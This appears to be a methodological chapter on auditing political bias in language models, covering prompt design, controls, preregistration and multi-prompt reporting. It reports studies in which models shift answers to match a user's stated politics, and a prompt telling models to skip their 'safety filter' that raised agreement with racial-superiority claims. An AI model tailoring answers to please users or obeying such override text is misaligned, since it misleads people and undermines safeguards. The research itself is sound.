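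Real labelling tasks show the same weakness in overall figures. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small models label tweets. Mistral identified tweets opposing abortion with an F1 of 0.65 and Qwen2.5 with an F1 of 0.55, yet both labelled 43.9 percent of tweets as opposed, when the gold figure was 67.5 percent. On hate speech, Zephyr's estimate of 43.0 percent matched the gold figure, although it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9 percent of the others. If the missed tweets had attacked one party and the wrongly flagged tweets another, the correct total would have hidden a large difference in how the model labelled tweets about each party.

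A prompt change can also correct the overall rate at which a model applies a label without changing the difference between groups. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and model labels for comments on German parties' TikTok videos. In all four sets of model labels, the share of comments marked anti-immigrant was higher for videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU than for videos from the far-right AfD. Human crowd workers gave roughly similar rates for all parties, between 19 and 26 percent. Splitting the question into two smaller ones lowered the models' rates by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party but did not change the order of the parties.

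A model can make more errors on some political groups than others for reasons that are not political in themselves. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) examined why models that predicted European Parliament votes from speeches did worst on right-wing and far-right groups. One reason was that the models tended to predict a "for" vote when uncertain. Another was that they treated phrases such as "national sovereignty" as signs of a vote against, even when the speaker used them to support a proposal.

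Group differences may not appear in every test. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that models' agreement with human annotators depended mainly on how much the humans disagreed with each other, rather than on their demographic group. The study compared groups of annotators, not groups of politicians named in the texts, but it suggests that a comparison between politicians can be distorted if one group's sentences are harder to label. Using the same sentences for both groups avoids this.

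Suppose an auditor tests each of 200 sentences twice, once with the name of a left-wing politician and once with that of a far-right one, and the label changes in 18 of them. The far-right politician gets the lower label in 14 of these, and the left-wing politician in 4. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. The auditor should repeat the test with several pairs of names, since the politicians in any one pair may differ in more than politics.

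A gap in the pilot does not by itself disqualify a prompt, because the audit is meant to find such gaps. A researcher who wants a tool for labelling news should prefer prompt A for its smaller gap, but an auditor testing the model for bias should not, because always choosing the prompt with the smallest gap would make any model look fair. The auditor should use the group check to find faults with an identifiable cause, such as a real politician among the solved examples or a parser that rejects one group's replies more often. If two sound prompts are equally accurate but give different gaps, the audit should include both.

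### A minimum level of accuracy

Accuracy still matters, because a prompt the model can't follow measures noise. If a share r of the replies has nothing to do with the sentence or the name, the expected gap shrinks:

measured gap = (1 − r) × gap among the meaningful replies

With a gap of 0.20 and r = 0.6, the audit would report only 0.08.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers replicated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 models and checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. A typical question was whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. As a baseline, the researchers also drew labels at random. Random labels created a false difference between groups in only 8 percent of cases, but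 missed 93 percent of the differences that human labels showed.

More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions. When F1 was below 0.5, the risk of a wrong conclusion was typically above 40 percent. But in one task, the risk was 50 percent even for labels with an F1 of 0.93.

These results support treating accuracy as a minimum requirement. An auditor might accept any prompt that has an F1 of at least 0.60 in every language and is within 0.03 of the best candidate, then choose the one with the fewest invalid replies. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the auditor has to set them before seeing the scores.

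### Judging the pilot behind the sentiment audit

Elbouanani and colleagues strengthened their pilot by using gold labels, testing several models and including Arabic, where a prompt developed in English was most likely to fail. The table lists the pilot's main weaknesses.

| Feature of the pilot | What it puts in doubt | What it does not put in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the seven models | Whether the prompt suited GPT-4o-mini, Aya-Expanse-32B and Qwen-72B as well as the others | The choice of prompt for the models it covered |
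| Three of the six languages | Whether the smaller gaps in Russian and Chinese partly reflect a less suitable prompt | The choice of prompt for English, French and Arabic |
| Scored on the 450 audit sentences | Whether F1 would be as high on new sentences | The existence of gaps between politicians, who all appear in the same sentences |
| Original names left in place | Whether the models read the sentence or relied on the name | That the models could produce usable labels |
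| Only F1 reported | Whether errors and invalid replies were spread evenly across political groups | Which of the three prompts was most accurate on average |

The models and languages missing from the pilot matter most for comparisons. The finding that larger models have larger gaps rests on two pairs, Llama 3 and Qwen, and the pilot covered both sizes only for Llama. The main audit measured accuracy for all 42 combinations of model and language, so a complete failure would have been visible afterwards. But those figures can't show whether another prompt would have worked better in Chinese, or for Qwen-72B. A Russian pilot might have revealed the mismatched words for "negative" in the Russian prompt.

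Reusing the audit sentences to choose the prompt is a minor problem here. If three prompts are equally good, picking the one with the highest score overstates its accuracy by about 0.85 standard errors on average. That is 0.017 if the standard error is 0.02, which is less than the nine-example prompt's lead of about 0.06 over the next best. The researchers could still have avoided the problem by testing the prompts on the sentences they discarded, which also had gold labels. They couldn't swap another politician's name into those sentences, but they could have used them to check whether a model does the task correctly.

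The original names are a more serious concern. If most of the sentences about an unpopular politician are negative, a model can get many of them right by recognising the name. This shortcut is useful in some tasks. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that telling models a speaker's political group improved their vote predictions for most groups. In a sentiment audit, however, the shortcut is the error being investigated, so choosing a prompt by F1 could favour one that encourages it. Scoring the candidate prompts with the names hidden or swapped would have avoided that risk.

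### Fictional names

Controls help show what causes a gap. Elbouanani and colleagues gave each of their 1,319 politicians a fictional counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country, with a name generated by GPT-4. Using the fictional names removed most of the differences between political groups. It also made the labels more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate.

Women's names still averaged higher than men's (+0.03 versus −0.01), and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Of the ten lowest-scoring names, three had the first name Vladimir and two had Boris. These effects could create a small political gap, because women were overrepresented on the left and Russian names on the far left.

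The gender imbalance would lower the far-right average by only about 0.006. Men's share of the far-right group was 15 percentage points higher than their share of the whole list, and the averages for women's and men's names differed by 0.04 (0.15 × 0.04 = 0.006). The effect of Russian and non-Western names is harder to judge because the paper gives no average for either.

Some of the fictional names were also less neutral than intended. Boris Gromov, one of the ten lowest, is also the name of a former governor of the Moscow region. Reginald Tyndall, also among the ten lowest, shares a surname with the founder of the far-right British National Party. The researchers acknowledge that they should have checked for politically charged names. An auditor can search for each name before using it and create two or three fictional counterparts for each politician, so that one charged name has less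 influence.

Elbouanani and colleagues conclude that political attributes are the main source of the bias. The control supports a somewhat weaker claim, because replacing a real name with a fictional one removes everything the model associates with the person, including fame, scandals and crimes as well as party. An auditor could isolate the effect of party by attaching party labels to the fictional names, much as Vallejo Vera and Driggers varied the party named with a statement. If "Anna Berg of the far-right party" scores lower than "Anna Berg of the centre-left party" in the same sentence, her personal reputation can't be the reason.

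### Content-free inputs and reversed statements

A content-free input replaces part of the item with text that carries no information, such as the "N/A" that Zhao and colleagues used to detect label bias. In a sentiment audit, replacing the sentence with "N/A" shows how the politician's name affects the label when there is nothing to judge. Replacing the name with "the politician" gives a baseline for each sentence.

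Suppose the expected score for "N/A" is −0.02 with the neutral placeholder, +0.03 with left-wing names and −0.17 with far-right names. Then the prompt has almost no general lean toward negative labels, and the far-right names account for most of the difference. If all three scores were near −0.17, the negative lean would come from the prompt or the labels rather than the politicians' names.

Testing the prompt on empty text such as "N/A" requires token probabilities or repeated samples, because greedy decoding might return "neutral" every time. Some models may also answer that there is no sentence to judge, so the auditor should try several kinds of empty text. Any correction based on the results has to be the same for every politician, because subtracting each politician's own "N/A" score would remove part of the bias the audit is meant to measure.

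Reversed statements do a similar job for questionnaires, which have no gold labels. In *Only a Little to the Left*, the researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite each of 89 political statements so that it expressed the opposite view, and one of them checked the results. Agreement with a reversed statement counted as disagreement with the original. For statements on one political side, they calculated bias as:

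Bias = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

A model that agrees with 40 left-wing statements gets the maximum score of 1. If it also agrees with all 40 reversed versions, the score becomes (40 − 40) / 80 = 0. The researchers do not count such a model as biased, because it has no consistent position.

A score of zero can therefore come from balance or from agreeing with everything, so the auditor should report how often the model accepted both versions of a statement. The reversals also have to be close opposites. In one pair, a respondent could reasonably reject both the original statement, that it is "good" to have a strong leader who can ignore parliament, and its reversal, that a democratic leader is "crucial".

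### Does the audit measure political bias?

These checks all concern construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is intended to measure. Agreement with gold labels is only one kind of evidence for it, called convergent validity. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed 50 tasks from leading journals in which researchers used language models to measure a social concept. For more than three-quarters of the tasks, the researchers compared the model's measurements with accepted ones, but they rarely reported other kinds of evidence, and for eight tasks they reported no validation.

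A high F1 in a pilot shows that a model's labels resemble human ones. To conclude from the audit that differences in results between politicians reflect political bias, researchers also need discriminant validity, meaning evidence that the test is not measuring something related but distinct, such as gender or fame. The fictional names provide some of that evidence.

Elbouanani and colleagues also found that politicians with similar views received similar labels. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the similarity was 0.92 for the European socialists Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, and 0.89 for the left-wing politicians Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn. These figures are consistent with labels that reflect politics, but they mean little without the score for a typical pair, because the sentence largely determines the label and even politicians with opposing views may have high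 similarity.

Validity can also differ between languages. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) raises the concern that translated tests are weak substitutes for tests written in the target language. The sentiment audit used professional translations for French and Spanish, and machine translations checked by native speakers for Russian, Arabic and Chinese. To check that the translations kept the original sentiment, an auditor could ask native speakers to label a sample of them without seeing the original labels.

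A good prompt cannot make up for a poor questionnaire. *Only a Little to the Left* criticises the Political Compass Test for its loaded statements, for irrelevant ones such as a claim about astrology, and for the lack of documentation on how its makers tested them. GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement from the test that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as an economically right-wing answer. It also agreed with a statement from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as economically left-wing.

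*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the more basic objection that "bias" means deviation from a correct value, and nobody has a clear definition of political neutrality. This is a serious problem for a questionnaire that treats the centre of a chart as neutral. It matters less for a sentiment audit, which only requires that a sentence get the same label whoever it names.

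### Fixing the prompt and the analysis in advance

An auditor who can choose a prompt after seeing the political scores can get almost any result. Baumann and colleagues tried five to seven prompts per task, looking for combinations of model and prompt that gave a wrong conclusion. In 94.4 percent of cases where human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, at least one combination produced one. Where the labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases and reversed it in 68.3 percent. Even with only the seven best models, some combination created a false difference in 69.7 percent of cases and hid a real one in 68.1 percent.

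An auditor who tries many prompts may find apparent political bias by chance. If an unbiased model had an independent 5 percent probability of showing a significant gap under each prompt, an auditor who tried 20 prompts would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Systematic errors raise the probability further. Even an honest auditor can make this mistake, since it is natural to keep adjusting a prompt until the results look plausible and then stop.

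In the same study, though, whether a prompt had examples and how detailed it was accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation in wrong conclusions. But the statistical model explained only about 15 percent of the variation, and it counted F1 separately, so any benefit a prompt had through better accuracy did not count as an effect of the prompt. The result suggests that no general style of prompt is safe, but changing a prompt's wording could still change the result of a particular audit.

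Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the results. For a political bias audit, the plan should include:

- the exact prompt in every language, with its examples and label order
- the models, their versions and the decoding settings
- the items, the politicians and the rule for assigning them to groups
- the treatment of invalid replies
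- the formula for the gap, the statistical test and the smallest gap that would matter
- any other prompts the auditor plans to run

A pilot may confirm the direction of a difference but not its size, so the smallest gap that matters needs particular care. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels for political news. On partisan topics where sentiment and perceived ideology were significantly linked, human and model labels agreed on the direction of the link, but zero-shot models consistently overestimated its strength.

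If the auditor finds a fault in a frozen prompt, such as a mistranslated label, they should correct it and record the change. If the audit has already begun, they should also report the results from both versions. If the prompt does much worse on the held-out sentences than in development, the auditor can return to step 3, but the next prompt will need a new held-out set because the old sentences are no longer unseen.

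## Repeating the audit across prompts and reporting the spread

A prompt that does well in a pilot is only one of many that an auditor could reasonably have used. When Röttger and colleagues changed only the opening question of their Political Compass prompt, GPT-3.5's (economic, social) score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), and Mistral 7B's moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings, but each moved about three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for the 2020 election.

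Asking how the model "perceives" a proposition produced the more moderate of GPT-3.5's two economic scores but the more left-wing of Mistral's. An auditor therefore can't correct for a wording by adding the same amount to every model's score.

Early audits rarely checked whether their results held across prompts. Of the 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, only three tested robustness in any way other than repeating the same prompts. Using a pilot to choose the best prompt doesn't remove the problem, because that prompt may have come out on top by luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes with the evaluation conditions, and that rankings are especially unstable when the evaluation budget is small.

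Adding sentences or politicians does not reduce the error that comes from using one prompt. If the political gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of σ, and the choice of sentences and politicians adds an error of e, the error of an average over n prompts is roughly:

error = √(σ² / n + e²)

Suppose σ is 0.055. A very large audit with one prompt might have e = 0.005, for a total error of 0.055. A smaller audit with nine prompts might have e = 0.02, for a total error of 0.027. With 100 sentences and 160 politicians, the nine-prompt audit would take 144,000 queries, about a quarter of what Elbouanani and colleagues used for one model in one language.

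### Building a set of prompts

An auditor starts by listing the features of the prompt that could reasonably have been different, such as the wording of the instruction, the solved examples and the order of the labels. Changes to these features should leave the question the same. A change that gives the model political information, such as the asker's party, belongs in a separate test.

Suppose an auditor has three wordings (W1 to W3), three choices of examples (none, set A or set B) and three label orders (L1 to L3). Testing every combination takes 27 prompts. Nine are enough to estimate the average effect of each factor if, for any two factors, every version of one appears exactly once with every version of the other. The table shows this design with invented gaps between left-wing and far-right politicians.

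| Prompt | Wording | Examples | Label order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1 | None | L1 | 0.18 |
| 2 | W1 | Set A | L2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | W1 | Set B | L3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | W2 | None | L2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | W2 | Set A | L3 | 0.17 |
| 6 | W2 | Set B | L1 | 0.13 |
| 7 | W3 | None | L3 | 0.06 |
| 8 | W3 | Set A | L1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | W3 | Set B | L2 | 0.08 |

To find the effect of wording, the auditor averages the results of the three prompts that use each version, which gives 0.20 for W1, 0.14 for W2 and 0.08 for W3. Each wording appears once with every set of examples and every label order, so their effects cancel out. The same calculation gives 0.12, 0.16 and 0.14 for the examples, and about 0.14 for every label order. Wording accounts for 88 percent of the variance between prompts, so the auditor should test more wordings before trying more label orders.

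The average gap across the nine prompts is 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.055. The standard deviation indicates how far the gap measured with another auditor's single prompt might be from the average. The standard error, 0.055 / √9 = 0.018, indicates how precisely the nine prompts estimate the average, and gives a 95 percent interval of 0.10 to 0.18. That interval treats the nine as a random sample of similar prompts, which is only approximately true of prompts that one person wrote.

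A small design also can't separate the effects of single factors from interactions, in which one factor's effect depends on another. If set A widened the gap only under W1, the extra gap would appear in prompt 2 and distort the estimate for L2 as well. The auditor can check a suspicious result by running the missing combinations.

The right number of prompts depends on how much they differ. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) describes choosing the number of questions for a stability test by drawing subsets of 4 to 128 questions, 500 times at each size, and looking for the smallest size at which the estimates stopped changing much from draw to draw. An auditor could do the same with prompt wordings. Nine prompts are few for estimating the spread, since the standard deviation they give has an error of about 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent for 50 prompts. *MEQA* (2025),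 a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives its top mark for using 50 or more diverse prompts per task and a low mark for reporting only the best prompt's result.

The average also depends on which prompts the auditor includes. *IssueBench* (2025), the collection of writing requests that Chalkidis later extended, took its 3,916 templates from real conversations with chatbots. It combines them with 212 issues, each framed in three ways, for a total of 2,490,576 prompts. Averaging over such templates shows roughly what users would see, which averaging over paraphrases the auditor invented does not.

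### Three hundred configurations

Debevc and colleagues built the most detailed design of this kind for the Political Compass Test. They tested eight models in 14 languages and sampled 300 prompts for each combination of model, quantization level and persona condition. Each prompt combined one version of every factor.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory text, such as the test's official disclaimer | 6 |
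| Instruction wording | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Answer keys, such as capital letters or numbers | 4 |
| Arrangement of options and keys | 4 |
| Short or long persona description | 2 |
| Persona wording | 5 |

These factors allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers chose 300 of them using Latin hypercube sampling. This is equivalent to giving each factor a list of 300 entries in which its versions appear about equally often, shuffling each list separately, and combining the entries at the same position in every list to form a prompt. Each language appears in about 21 prompts and each instruction wording in about 60. With 62 propositions per prompt, each set of 300 prompts produces 18,600 questions. Because the direct-scoring experiment read token probabilities, all of it took only about 40 hours of processor time on A100 chips, while the smaller English experiment with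 written answers took about 672 hours on other chips.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model that separates each factor's contribution to the coordinates. They express each contribution as a standard deviation in compass points, so a factor with a value of 0.5 typically moves the coordinate by about half a point. Language was one of the strongest factors, often shifting the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

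Debevc and colleagues describe the shifts from instruction wording and answer keys as non-trivial but do not give a range for them. Wording had a statistically significant effect on both axes for all seven models larger than one billion parameters. Answer keys did too, except on the social axis for Qwen3-8B (p = 0.16). However, with 5,400 configurations per model, even a small effect reaches significance. A separate hate-speech task gives a better idea of how much wording matters. Changing it moved the average probability of the answer "hate" by 0.22 for Gemma 3 1B and by 0.06 to 0.10 for the other models.

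Changing the language shifted the coordinates but usually did not change the order of the political personas that the researchers asked the models to play. For example, a left-libertarian persona stayed closer to the left-libertarian region than to the right-authoritarian one across the tested languages. Scores shifted about as much in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian as in French and German, so the size of the shift does not simply depend on the amount of training text in a language.

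Language may matter more in open-ended writing. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 passages from 11 models in 16 languages and estimated where each model's neutral text fell between its texts for and against a position. The prompting language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. The models also shifted in similar ways across languages and topics. A ranking of models could therefore hold across languages even if every model's score changes, but an English-only audit gives little information about the scores in other languages.

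The list of factors to vary needs care because some prompt changes are more than neutral rewordings. One introductory text that Debevc and colleagues tested told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the experiment with written answers, this text moved every model variant toward the authoritarian side, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with a proposition about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on a four-option scale. Because the text tells the model to go along with the statement, a design that includes it partly measures how closely the model follows that instruction.

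### When a score near the centre means nothing

Random answers average out at the centre of the chart, so a small spread around it across many prompts could look like stable moderation.

Asking the model to play different political roles shows this. Gemma 3 1B, which answered at chance level without a role, also stayed near the centre in every role. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 without a role, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. To move this far, a model must be using the content of the persona and the propositions.

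When the prompt assigned no role, the share of economic answers that leaned left rose with model size in both families, for example from 0.55 to 0.67 for Qwen 3. Larger models may therefore appear further left partly because they are better able to answer the questions at all. An auditor who finds a central score should run this role test before calling the model neutral.

### Eleven models and thirty prompt versions

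*Only a Little to the Left* tested whether the direction of the lean stays the same when both the prompt and the questionnaire change. The researchers combined political items from the World Values Survey with statements from the Political Compass Test, 89 in total, and sorted them into economic and cultural questions. They used three versions of each statement (original, reworded and reversed) and paired each version with ten openings, one of which was blank, making 30 prompts per statement. They ran every prompt three times on 11 models, which gave the 88,110 responses.

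The measure of overall lean combines the two bias scores for left-wing and right-wing statements:

Lean = (bias toward right-wing statements − bias toward left-wing statements) / 2

A lean of −1 means a fully left-wing pattern and +1 a fully right-wing one. If a model's bias is +0.5 toward left-wing statements and −0.3 toward right-wing ones, its lean is −0.4.

Nine of the ten openings asked for free text, so the researchers trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled replies to sort the answers into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. It reached an F1 of 0.93 on test replies, but only after the researchers removed every reply it classified with less than 90 percent confidence, about a third of the data. Hedged replies may be harder to classify. If so, the removed replies differ from the rest, and the reported lean may be too strong.

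The instruction-tuned models leaned left by varying amounts across the different prompt openings. GPT-3.5 moved the most, and GPT-4 was close to neutral when the prompt asked for its opinion. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, could switch between left and right. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left after "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right after "Please respond to the provided statement". The confidence filter also removed more of the base models' replies, so some of their variation is probably noise.

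One opening asked for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of free text. For eight of the 11 models, the lean measured this way differed greatly from the average under the other openings, in no consistent direction. An auditor who wants an average over free-text prompts therefore can't use a rating scale instead.

The choice of questionnaire also changed the order of the models, which an audit that varied only the prompt would not have shown. The rank correlation between the two questionnaires (Kendall's tau) was 0.60 for cultural questions and 0.71 for economic ones. A tau of 0.60 means that about 80 percent of model pairs had the same left-right order on both questionnaires.

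All 11 models are old. Some of the ten openings changed the question rather than paraphrasing it. For example, "Decide on the truthfulness of this statement" turns it into a question of fact. This variation makes the consistent direction of the instruction-tuned models more convincing.

### Prompts that identify the asker

A prompt can also carry information about who wrote it. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with six models and 30,990 responses. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, for which answers from real Democrats and Republicans are available.

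The panel questions were scored by how far a model's answer was, on average, from the answers of each party's supporters. Suppose a question has three ordered options, which Democrats choose 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time and Republicans 10, 30 and 60 percent. If the model chooses the first option, its average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 steps from the Democrats and 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5 steps from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats.

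In the main test, which used the 500 most divisive panel questions, opening the prompt with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 to +2, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint, and the sixth, GPT-4o, moved from −1.12 to −0.50.

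| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not identified | 70–77% |
| Academic auditor | Within 5 points of the figure above for each model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Measured by distance from the relevant party's answers, the conservative sentence moved the models 8.0 times as far as the progressive one. Part of this asymmetry arises because the models already answered more like Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions, which left little room to move further in that direction. Based on the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive sentence covered about 58 percent of the available room and the conservative one about 61 percent.

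Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default prompt suggests a left-leaning asker. For 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted. The models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time by default, 87 percent with a progressive asker and 19 percent with a conservative one. When asked to describe the default asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies.

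This evidence is suggestive, but a model that considers the Democratic answer correct might also assume that the asker wants it. The researchers acknowledge that models' accounts of their reasoning may not match how they produce answers. They also note that models with a stronger initial lean moved further right (r = 0.80), but with six models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

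On the same 30 questions, describing the asker as a student, an ordinary American or a retiree moved the distance from Democrats by only −0.01 to +0.04, compared with +0.47 for a conservative Republican. Repeated sampling and greedy decoding did not change the main result. The left-wing lean is therefore fairly stable across non-partisan askers, but it can't be used to predict what a conservative who mentions their politics will see.

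A user can also reveal a political side through vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with paired questions that differed in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. The newer models were not uniformly more stable. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, compared with at most 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

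Their results also complicate the idea that models move more easily to the right. Compared with neutral survey questions, liberal-coded wording and premises moved answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and conservative-coded ones by only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. The two studies do not contradict each other, because wording and a stated identity are different signals, but an auditor should test both directions rather than assume which is stronger.

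### Variation caused by the scoring rule

Some of the variation between prompts comes from how auditors score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared rigid scoring methods, such as matching an exact format or reading the probabilities of the answer options, with a language model that judged whether each written answer was correct.

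On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics questions, though, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

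Individual answers can change even when the totals are stable. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, while for the other 27 percent, correctness varied with the template.

This explanation applies only in part to political audits. In the paraphrase test by Röttger and colleagues, Mistral gave valid answers to all the multiple-choice prompts and GPT-3.5 to 98.4 percent, so unreadable replies cannot explain shifts of three points. Both models also contradicted themselves on some propositions in their free-text replies, which GPT-4 classified almost perfectly. The explanation could more easily account for the results of Debevc and colleagues, because they read the probabilities of answer keys, a method that Hua and colleagues found unreliable. Political questions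 also lack correct answers, which may leave models more room to change their reply.

Replacing rigid matching with a judge adds another prompt that can affect the score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models the same task in two equivalent wordings. One judge preferred the same response under both wordings for eight of ten questions, and the other for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to try a second wording of the judge's instructions. The choice of judge can also affect the score. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues collected open-ended answers from open-weight models, and the share of pairs that changed sides ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which of three judges scored them.

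### No stable lean, or a stable direction?

One reading of these results is that a language model has no political lean to measure, because it can produce many viewpoints and each prompt selects one. This reading fits the base models that changed sides after a small change of wording and the models that answered like Republicans after one sentence about the asker. On this view, averaging over prompts gives a precise number that describes only the auditor's choice of prompts.

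On the other reading, training gives a model a default direction and the prompt affects how strongly it appears. The instruction-tuned models in *Only a Little to the Left* stayed on the left across prompt openings, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in one quadrant across ten wordings. Röttger and colleagues take a position in between. The models they tested gave the same answer to some propositions under every wording, but their answers to others varied as if drawn from a range of opinions.

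The second reading fits the evidence better for instruction-tuned models and non-political changes to the prompt. Those changes often altered the size of the lean but seldom its direction. The second reading fails when the prompt reveals the asker's politics, because the direction then changes in many models. An auditor can therefore report a default direction, provided the report says which prompt changes didn't reverse it. The report also needs to give the spread in the size of the lean across prompts, and to show the effect of political cues separately. Averaging over conservative and progressive askers could produce a score near zero for a model that simply agrees with both.

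### A reporting template

The table lists what another researcher needs to repeat and interpret a multi-prompt audit. The right-hand column gives an example using the nine invented prompts above and an invented model.

| Item | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Question and groups | Do labels for the same sentence differ between left-wing and far-right politicians? 100 English sentences, 20 politicians in each of eight groups |
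| Exact prompts | All nine in full, with the design table and the pilot results for each |
| Solved examples | None, or one of two sets of nine; three per label, invented names, same order for every politician |
| Label rule | One word: negative, neutral or positive. The program ignores capitals and final punctuation and counts everything else as invalid |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, no constrained decoding, at most five output tokens, one reply per prompt |
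| Model version and date | Example-32B, weights of 4 March 2026; run on 10–12 November 2026 |
| Invalid replies | Left 0.4%, far right 1.1%; the average gap could lie between 0.12 and 0.15 depending on the missing labels |
| Average result | Left +0.03, far right −0.11, gap 0.14; 95% interval across prompts 0.10 to 0.18 |
| Spread across prompts | Standard deviation 0.055, range 0.06 to 0.22; the gap has the same sign under all nine |
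| Largest factor | Instruction wording, with average gaps of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.08 |
| Political cues, tested separately | Prompt 6 gives a gap of 0.13 with no stated asker, 0.11 with a conservative one and 0.14 with a progressive one |

The auditor should publish the gap under each prompt as well as the average, so readers can recalculate the average without any prompts they consider unfair. Leaving out the three prompts with W1, for example, lowers the average gap from 0.14 to 0.11.

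An auditor could accurately report that, under all nine English prompts, the model labelled sentences more negatively when they named far-right politicians, that the gap averaged 0.14 points, and that a single prompt could have given a gap as small as 0.06 or as large as 0.22. The audit would not support claims about other languages, open-ended writing or later versions of the model.
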